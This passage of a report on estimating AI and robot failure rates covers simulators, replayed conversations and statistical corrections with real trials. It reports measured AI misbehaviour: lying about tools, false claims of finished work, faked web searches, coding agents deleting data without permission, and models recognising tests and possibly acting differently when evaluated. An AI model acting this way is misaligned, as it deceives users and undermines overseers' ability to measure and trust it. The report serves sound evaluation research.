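| Mean error for each task, policy and setting | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Ctrl-World overstated success most in the hard cases that a robustness test is meant to find, where the policies rarely succeeded. A line fitted to its results predicts about 9% success where the true rate is zero, and about 100% where the true rate is 100%.

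DreamTrue's overall success rate was almost exactly right, although 23 of its 240 videos showed the wrong outcome. Some showed successes as failures and others showed failures as successes, and these errors nearly cancelled out because 60% of the attempts were failures. They would not cancel out for a better policy. If DreamTrue made both errors at these rates for a policy that truly succeeds 95% of the time, its videos would show success only about 85% of the time, so the policy would appear to fail about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

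To reduce false successes, Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that the robot might miss, and had the world model generate videos of the results. A second model, trained on videos in which people had marked defects, scored the generated videos. The researchers then trained the world model to score higher. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%.

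Making a world model less optimistic doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that training on new policy failures reduced one model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model also gave lower values to actions that succeed. A model that always predicted failure would have no optimism, but it would be useless for choosing between policies.

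An automatic judge can overestimate the success rate even when the video is accurate. *GroundedDream* (2026) describes a judge that graded 500 simulator videos. It labelled 24 of the 224 failures as successes and missed only 8 of the 276 successes, so its estimated success rate was 58.4%, when the true rate was 55.2%. A tester who knows these error rates can correct for them, as with any other grader, but this doesn't correct the world model's own errors.

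### Why a fixed adjustment doesn't work

If a simulator were always wrong by the same amount, a tester could measure the error once and correct for it. In some results, the error is nearly constant. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed real scenes in simulation and tested policies of three designs on two tasks. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in five of the six combinations of design and task. In the sixth, the simulated and real rates were equally low, so adding ten points to the simulated rate would have made a poor policy look better than it was.

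Simulated success rates sometimes seem to predict real ones without adjustment. In *WorldComposer* (2026), simulated and real success rates for four policies on three tasks had a correlation of 0.91 and were close to equal. This result applies only to those tasks, and an average can hide a very large error on one task.

*X2Real* (2026) shows how large such an error can be. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.84 across all its tasks and 0.96 for general handling tasks. But one task, placing a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf, succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. When the simulated robot placed the glasses badly, their legs could fold, and the policy could not handle folded glasses, so it kept trying and failing. On general tasks, the policy could often make up for differences between simulation and reality by retrying.

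So the size and direction of the error can depend on the simulator, the task, the policy and the outcome. SureSim and SimVerity, covered in a later section, use real trials to correct simulated results.

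## Whether replayed conversations predict behaviour after release

Robot researchers have to build the scenes they simulate, but the developer of a chatbot already has realistic inputs in the conversations people hold with the current model. Williams and colleagues replayed such conversations with newer models to forecast how often they would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real traffic. They call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

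1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
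4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and use it to measure the share of new replies that show it. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

Because the prefixes are a random sample of real use, the tester doesn't have to estimate how common each kind of input is or reweight the results. However, the sample comes from the old model's users, who may ask for different things once the new model arrives. Each replay also covers only one reply, so it misses problems that would develop later in the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

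The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work.

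### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with real rates, one for each behaviour in each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts and real rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's real rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

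A high correlation between forecast and real rates is only limited evidence that the simulation helps, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulated forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, compared with about 0.87 when the previous model's real rates are used as the forecasts.

These six behaviours show how much the accuracy varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

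| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been much more accurate.

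Before seeing the real rates for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had registered the prediction that their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast with this formula:

loss = −*r* × log *p* − (1 − *r*) × log(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest when the forecast *p* equals the real rate *r*. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the prediction failed. Three behaviours largely decided the result. Lying about tools strongly favoured the simulation, but fabricated facts and calculator hacking together favoured the no-change assumption even more strongly.

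The simulation was more useful when rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

The direction of a change was easier to forecast than the rate. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among harmful-content behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model failed any prompt, so the test gave no direction. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation got the direction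 right for 84% of the larger changes.

The direction of a change is easier to predict than its size because it comes from comparing replays of both models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. For hateful content, the replays gave rates of 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 17.8 and 39.0. The replays underestimated both rates but correctly showed a rise.

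The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered one set before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release but before looking at the real rates. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison. The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in forecasting rates was not statistically significant with the first set (*p* = 0.13), clear with the second (*p* = 0.006), and marginal after the corrections (*p* = 0.047). None of the three versions significantly beat the assumption that rates would not change.

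Replays can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that their automated search of the replays would have caught it before release. A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new misbehaviour. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, so the researchers concluded that no new behaviour was that common. This assumes that the search finds everything that appears at least ten times, and the main evidence for that is one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in the sample at all, so finding it would require the methods for rare failures described earlier.

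### Dividing the error in two

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / real rate)

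The forecast is the rate on old prefixes. The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed inputs, because both of its rates use the same model and replay environment. The second measures the effect of the environment, because both of its rates use the same model and source of conversations.

Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, a replay on the new conversations gives 30, and the real rate is 60. The change in inputs made the forecast a third too low, and the environment halved it, so the forecast is a third of the real rate. The two errors can also cancel. If the replay on the new conversations had given 10 and the real rate had been 20, the forecast would have been correct only because the errors offset each other.

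For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product, which they have since fixed. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so prefixes from the most recent weeks may give better forecasts.

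Changed inputs may matter more for other models. The four models were similar products released within months of each other, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, when an assistant that could only read text begins to accept photographs, the old conversations contain no requests that include photographs.

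A developer can check the environment before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and reported a median error of 1.5 in its system card for GPT-5.6, a report published with the model. It then forecast only relative changes, such as a fall of about 30% in how often the new model would misrepresent its work. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. To make a forecast checkable, a developer has to keep the old measuring procedure until the real results arrive.

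### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. The files and services have usually changed since the original task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, replaying conversations from GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. The simulator had access to the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

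To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge the real and simulated endings of each task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. However, the judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might notice more differences. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones, which is better evidence for a forecast than realism alone.

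The simulation has since predicted at least one real change in coding agents. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same comparison for a later model. In replays of 54,218 coding tasks, an automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about internal use, because outside customers give the models different work.

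*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with simulated tools that return invented responses. A batch of 100 simulated runs takes less than ten minutes, and these tests have exposed failed tool calls before customers encountered them. Nubank uses the results to improve its agents but still relies on live tests to decide which to deploy.

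### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than real use. Williams and colleagues measured it by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier runs and asking whether each came from a test or a real user. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its written reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

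These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. The researchers therefore also searched the model's reasoning during the original runs. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

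Recognition biases a sandbox estimate if the model fails at a different rate when it recognises the test:

sandbox failure rate = *q* × *f*(recognised) + (1 − *q*) × *f*(unrecognised)

*q* is the share of tests that the model recognises, and the *f* terms are its failure rates when it does and does not recognise a test. Suppose the allergen assistant guesses at 10% of unreadable labels when it treats the request as real, but at 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the sandbox rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. Shoppers would get guesses at the 10% rate, which is more than three times as high.

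A sandbox can also overstate the failure rate. OpenAI notes that a model may behave carelessly because it mistakes a realistic environment for a toy one. Whether the model recognises a test probably matters less when it fails for lack of ability. An assistant that can't make out the small print on a label will misread it in any setting, but recognising a test may affect whether it admits that it can't read the label.

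Replayed conversations largely avoided this problem with GPT-5.2, because they began with messages from real users. The model labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

Simulated runs seem to match real traffic less closely for newer models. In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation. OpenAI relies more on a test in which a judge model, shown a simulated run and a real one, picked the simulated run as real 42.6% of the time. But that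 test measures whether a different model can tell the two apart side by side, and GPT-6 Astra may have detected other clues.

GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed signs of evaluation awareness. This suggests that evaluation awareness doesn't explain the difference, though the check misses any awareness that the models didn't put into words. In its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, the research organisation Apollo Research found expressed evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on the reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI saw even more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

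### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside testers rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the release of their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

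*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they can't show whether a rate has doubled. For each behaviour, the paper also ranked the models by simulated rate and by real rate, and the two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.57.

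Predictions from WildChat were least accurate where people's use of AI has changed most. Errors were much larger for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have completed work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outside testers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders in the main study could see. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error on deceptive behaviours only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose more for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to identify without knowing how uncertain the model was.

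Testers can give the same public conversations to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. For 11 of the models, they could compare their ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poor handling of uncertainty. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that everyday conversations can predict rare and serious failures. Grading with an OpenAI model may also have favoured OpenAI's models, and nobody could check the other companies' real rates of misaligned replies.

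### What a version for photographs would need

Williams and colleagues excluded every conversation with a file attachment, so their results do not validate the method for uploaded photographs. OpenAI's later forecasts covered ChatGPT conversations and coding tasks. For images, the GPT-6 Astra system card instead reports results on a separate set of disallowed requests that combine pictures and text, which gives no failure rate for ordinary use. No one appears to have published a version of deployment simulation for photographs, audio or screens that has been checked against real use.

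Adding the attachments would not be enough for the allergen assistant, because the study's graders counted a reply as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicated that the information was untrue. They would not have counted a reply in which the assistant misread "sesame" and told the shopper that the jar was safe. To catch that error, the grader would need to know what the label says, which means having people read a sample of the photographs or matching each product to its manufacturer's ingredients list.

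The developer would also have to store the photographs, with users' permission, exactly as the assistant received them. Removing a name from a text usually leaves the question intact, but blurring a face, an address or a prescription in a photograph of a label changes the input and could hide the words that the shopper asked about. Written summaries like those of Ye and colleagues would protect privacy but wouldn't test whether the model misreads labels. The replay would have to resize and compress each photograph as the real app does, since a different procedure could remove small print and add to the environment error.

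Follow-up questions are also hard to replay realistically, because the new assistant receives the earlier conversation with the old assistant's description of the photograph still in it. If the old assistant missed the sesame, the new one may repeat the mistake, although in real use it would have written the description itself. And if the new assistant asks for a clearer photograph, the log doesn't contain the picture the shopper would have taken next. A tester could measure the effect of the old description by replaying some conversations from the first photograph onwards, but testing requests for new photographs would need a pilot with real users.

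For audio, the developer would need the original recordings, because a transcript leaves out background noise and pauses. Testing a live voice assistant would also require a simulated speaker who reacts when the assistant interrupts. When an agent operates a computer, every click changes the next screen, so the simulator would have to restore the applications as they were or generate the screens that would have followed. Generated screens could hide failures, as some generated robot videos did.

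The developer could test any of these versions before a release by replaying the current assistant on its own photographs, recordings or screens. If the assistant missed allergens much less often in the replay than in its real answers to the same photographs, a forecast for the next version would probably be too low as well.

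## Correcting sandbox estimates with real trials

OpenAI could check its forecasts against real conversations only after release. Before release, a tester can run a few real trials and use them to correct the sandbox result. The RoboART and Veo studies used real trials to judge their predictions, but such trials can also remove a prediction's average error if the tester runs a matching simulation for each one.

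### Adding the average difference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For averages, it is the same as what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. In a sandbox test, the simulated results are the predictions and the real trials are the measurements:

corrected estimate = average simulated result over *N* scenes + average of (real − simulated) over *n* paired scenes

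In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The tester draws 50 more scenes from the same source and tests the robot on each one in both simulation and reality. It succeeds in 68% of them in simulation and 56% in reality. The simulation overestimated the success rate on these scenes by 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 + (0.56 − 0.68), or 58%.

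The real trials alone would give 56%. The extra two points come from the large simulation, which suggests that the 50 paired scenes were slightly harder than average. Without the correction, the 1,000 simulated scenes would give a 95% interval from 67% to 73%, which is narrow but far too high.

The variance of the corrected estimate has two parts:

variance = variance of simulated results / *N* + variance of (real − simulated) / *n*

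More simulation reduces only the first part. The second depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcome of each scene, which the averages don't show. These two simulators have the same averages on the 50 paired scenes:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 27 | 19 |
| Success only in simulation | 7 | 15 |
| Success only in reality | 1 | 9 |
| Failure in both | 15 | 7 |
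| Corrected estimate | 58% | 58% |
| 95% interval | 47% to 69% | 39% to 77% |

The 50 real trials alone give an interval from 42% to 70%. Simulator A narrows it, but simulator B makes it much wider because its results barely correlate with the real ones and add only noise. Running simulator A on a million scenes instead of 1,000 would narrow its interval by less than half a percentage point on each side.

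### How many real trials the correction saves

This correction helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. When simulated and real results vary by similar amounts, that requires a correlation above about 0.5. A later version of the method avoids most of the harm from a poor simulator by giving it less weight:

tuned estimate = average real result + *λ* × (average simulated result over *N* scenes − average simulated result over the paired scenes)

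Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original correction, and *λ* = 0 leaves out the simulator. The best *λ*, which the tester estimates from the paired scenes, is about 0.7 for simulator A and close to 0 for simulator B.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for the tuned version. If simulations are plentiful, the number of real trials needed falls by about the square of the correlation:

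| Correlation between simulated and real results | Real trials needed to match 100 without simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

Simulator A's correlation is 0.69, so its 50 paired trials give about as much information as 90 real trials without the simulator. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the benefit of extra predictions levelled off once there were 10 to 20 predictions for every real measurement. The rule was least accurate with fewer than about 25 real measurements.

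Predictions save less human work when failures are rare. Chen and colleagues planned a study to estimate the share of skin images showing melanoma, which was 1.8%. Their best image model ranked images fairly well but reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. The same problem affects predictions from automatic graders. The grader described earlier caught every failure and wrongly flagged 2% of correct answers. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, it would save 96% of the human marking if half the answers were failures, but only 33% if 1% were.

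Tuning *λ* also adds variance, because the tester must estimate it from the same few real trials. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when tuning still reduces the variance overall. If results follow a bell curve and simulations are unlimited, the correlation must be above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.35 for 10 real trials, 0.24 for 20 and 0.14 for 50. With a useless simulator and 50 real trials, tuning increases the variance by only about 2%, so the greater danger is an interval that is too narrow.

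The usual formula treats the estimated *λ* as exact, so it gives a narrower interval than real trials alone would, even when the tuned estimate is less precise. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 real measurements, the tuned intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the real trials in half, estimating *λ* on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. With 20 trials, this raises the required correlation to 0.35.

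A tester comparing two assistants can apply the same correction to the difference between their results on each input. The value of this correction depends on how well the simulated difference predicts the real one. A simulator could predict well which labels are hard for both assistants without predicting which assistant will do better on a given label.

### SureSim

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the original correction to robot policies. Its method, SureSim, produces intervals that are valid even with few trials, provided the scenes are a random sample and the scores have known limits.

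They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A robot arm tried to pick up each object and put it on a plate or in a box, both in reality and in a physics simulator. More than 2,100 other 3D models were used for the extra simulated scenes. The scores included partial credit, such as half a point for grasping an object without placing it, so they aren't success rates.

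The table shows results from 60 paired evaluations, averaged over 100 random selections:

| | Single-task policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real − simulated | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

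For the single-task policy, which had learned only to move a tomato, adding 700 simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Based on the variances alone, simulations should reduce the number of real trials needed by nearly half for this policy and by about a third for π0 with four starting positions. The actual reductions were smaller, probably because intervals that are valid for small samples have to be wider.

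The saving disappeared when π0 was tested only from the three easier starting positions. It nearly always succeeded from these, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. This is discouraging for testers of products nearly ready for release.

A better simulator can reduce the number of real trials needed much further. *Sim2Val* (2025) combined driving logs with simulated versions of the same drives. For one measure, the distance to the nearest object at intersections, real and simulated values had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 paired samples gave a confidence interval as narrow as 807 real samples alone. However, Badithela and colleagues found that this method's intervals can miss the true value too often when there are few real trials.

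Testers can sometimes raise the correlation without more real trials. A single simulated attempt may fail by chance, so Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real starting position. A tester of the allergen assistant could run it several times on each generated label and average the results.

### Drawing the paired scenes at random

The correction assumes that the average gap between simulation and reality is the same in the paired scenes as in the scenes the robot will face. SureSim therefore requires the tester to draw all the scenes from the target distribution and choose at random which ones to use for real trials. If a tester of the allergen assistant photographs only flat packets because they are easy to find, the correction won't account for errors in the generated images of jars. Photographing more packets would narrow the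 interval but wouldn't fix this problem.

*Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives an example in which a tester estimates a clothing-image classifier's errors on images rotated by 20 degrees. The tester needed labels for some rotated images to reach the required precision, because no number of labels for upright images was enough.

The tester can choose jars more often for real trials and reweight the results, as in importance sampling. Every group still needs a reasonable chance of being chosen, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains.

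SureSim's experiment met the requirement only approximately. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they treated their 120 objects as the target distribution and took the extra simulated objects from a public library. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects. This difference remains in the corrected estimate, which is about 0.78, although the real average was 0.83. If the library objects are harder, the estimate applies to a different mix of objects from the one used in the real trials.

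The tester also shouldn't measure the simulator's error with the same paired results used to adjust it, because the measured gap would be too small. The tester can use some pairs to adjust the simulator and the rest for the correction.

### When a simulated pass becomes a real failure

An accurate average can still hide many wrong verdicts on individual scenes. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measure these directly with the false clearance risk:

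false clearance risk = probability of failure in reality, given a pass in simulation

In the invented example, the robot passed 34 of the 50 paired scenes in each simulator. It failed 7 of simulator A's 34 scenes in reality and 15 of simulator B's, so the false clearance risks are 21% and 44%, although both simulators lead to the same corrected estimate of how often the robot will succeed. The false clearance risk matters more than that estimate to someone who plans to approve individual tasks based on the robot passing them in simulation.

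Zhan and colleagues studied software that controls smart-home devices. They ran 240 commands to switch lights on or off in a simulator called SimuHome and repeated them in a real home, checking each light after a set delay, sometimes as short as 0.05 seconds. A camera recorded whether the light was actually on. SimuHome passed all 240 trials on every check, but the real results depended on what the researchers checked:

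| Check in the real home | Failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The system's report that the command was complete | 240 |
| The light's state according to the software | 20 |
| The light's state according to the camera | 42 |
| The light's state after it had settled | 0 |

The camera's 42 failures give a false clearance risk of 17.5%. All of them happened when a light had been commanded to turn off but was still on at the time of the check. Every light eventually switched as commanded, so a tester who looked only at the final state would have found no failures. Zhan and colleagues chose lights because a delay of a fraction of a second is harmless for a lamp. They are more concerned about devices such as a heater on a smart plug, where software may be the only evidence that the device is off.

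The correction from the previous sections would not have reduced the number of real trials needed here. Every test passed in the simulator, so the simulated results had no variation and the corrected estimate would equal the estimate from the real trials alone. The robot that broke tableware rules in none of its 90 simulated attempts but in 53 of its 90 real ones is a similar case, with a false clearance risk of 59%.

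Before each session, Zhan and colleagues checked that the camera could distinguish a light that was on from one that was off. Changing daylight made some sessions unusable. When the evidence was inadequate, they recorded an abstention instead of a pass, and they published the number of abstentions. A tester should similarly count unreadable photographs.

They also tried to predict which simulated passes would fail. For each combination of check, action and type of setup, they estimated the risk from earlier trials as (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1), where *k* of *n* passes had failed. They fixed these estimates before testing a new setup, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all 11 sessions, the predictions were more accurate than a baseline that ignored which property the test was checking. However, a simple record of each device's past delays was more accurate than the predictions in seven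 of the last eight sessions, when lighting was controlled. Local measurements may therefore predict failures better when conditions are stable.

The risk can also change completely from one building to another. In 200 trials at an office and a second home, no simulated pass failed on the software's reports or the settled state. The switches there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. The cameras at those sites couldn't be used to judge events shorter than a second, so nobody knows whether the lights had the same brief delays. Zhan and colleagues warn that the risk must be estimated again if any condition of the test changes.

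### Why a second simulator didn't help

A tester without access to real devices might run a second simulator and trust only the cases that both pass. This works if the simulators make different mistakes. If each wrongly passed 20% of real failures, independently of the other, both would pass only 4% of them. But if they left out the same feature of the real world, both would pass the same 20%.

Zhan and colleagues replayed 160 of the light trials in another simulator, S5-HES. It updates every tenth of a second, so it could not be used to check the light's brief state in the 40 trials with a delay of 0.05 seconds. In the other 120, its results always matched SimuHome's, and the camera had recorded failures in 21 of those trials. Requiring both simulators to pass lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded a quarter of the trials, since S5-HES identified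 no failures that SimuHome had missed.

Two simulators of different devices might produce conflicting results more often, and the conflicts would show the tester where to run real trials. Matching results are harder to interpret, because both simulators may leave out the same conditions. If two image generators both draw ingredients lists in sharp, even print, the allergen assistant could read the labels well in both sets of images, and the tester still wouldn't know how it handles a smudged one.

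### What a published estimate must state

A reader can judge a published failure rate only if the report describes how the tester produced it. For the allergen assistant, a sufficient description could be as short as this (the figures are invented):

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Result | The assistant misses a listed allergen on 4% of photographs (95% interval 2.4% to 5.6%) |
| Inputs | 5,000 generated labels, each for a different product |
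| Oracle | An automatic grader for the generated labels, and two people with the manufacturers' ingredients lists for the real photographs |
| Weights | Products drawn in proportion to their share of a pilot log from March |
| Paired trials | 400 of the products, chosen at random and photographed by shoppers; correlation 0.6; 11 photographs unreadable and counted separately |
| Expiry | A new model, prompt or image-compression setting, or a launch in another country |

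Testers should state whether they sampled the inputs from real use or searched for failures. They should also report the weights with their source and a range.

Readers need to know who or what judged the answers (the oracle), how often that judge was wrong, and whether the system under test had access to the checks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, points out that a success rate means something different if the agent could read the check it had to pass. In the example, people judge the real photographs, so the correction also removes the automatic grader's average error on the generated labels.

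If testers ran no paired trials, they should say so in the report, and readers should treat the estimate as a result about the sandbox. Otherwise, testers should report how many they ran, how they chose them, and the gap between simulated and real results. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing the gap with its uncertainty, which can be large. For simulator A, the gap was 12 points, with an interval from about 1 to 23. A correlation from so few pairs is also imprecise. Simulator A's 0.69 is compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 0.8, so using it could reduce the number of real trials needed by anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds. Testers should also report how many simulated passes failed in reality.

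An estimate is no longer valid when the model, its settings, its users or the method of measurement changes, and even a small change can be enough. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a robot control program that succeeded 94% of the time in familiar conditions but 9% of the time after someone moved the camera, because the program relied on a fixed camera position without checking it. The survey also describes a proposal to store each conclusion with the evaluator that produced it, so that the conclusion expires when the evaluator changes. The developer of the allergen assistant could do the same with the assistant's failure rate. After each update, the developer could have people photograph a new random sample of products before publishing the rate again.
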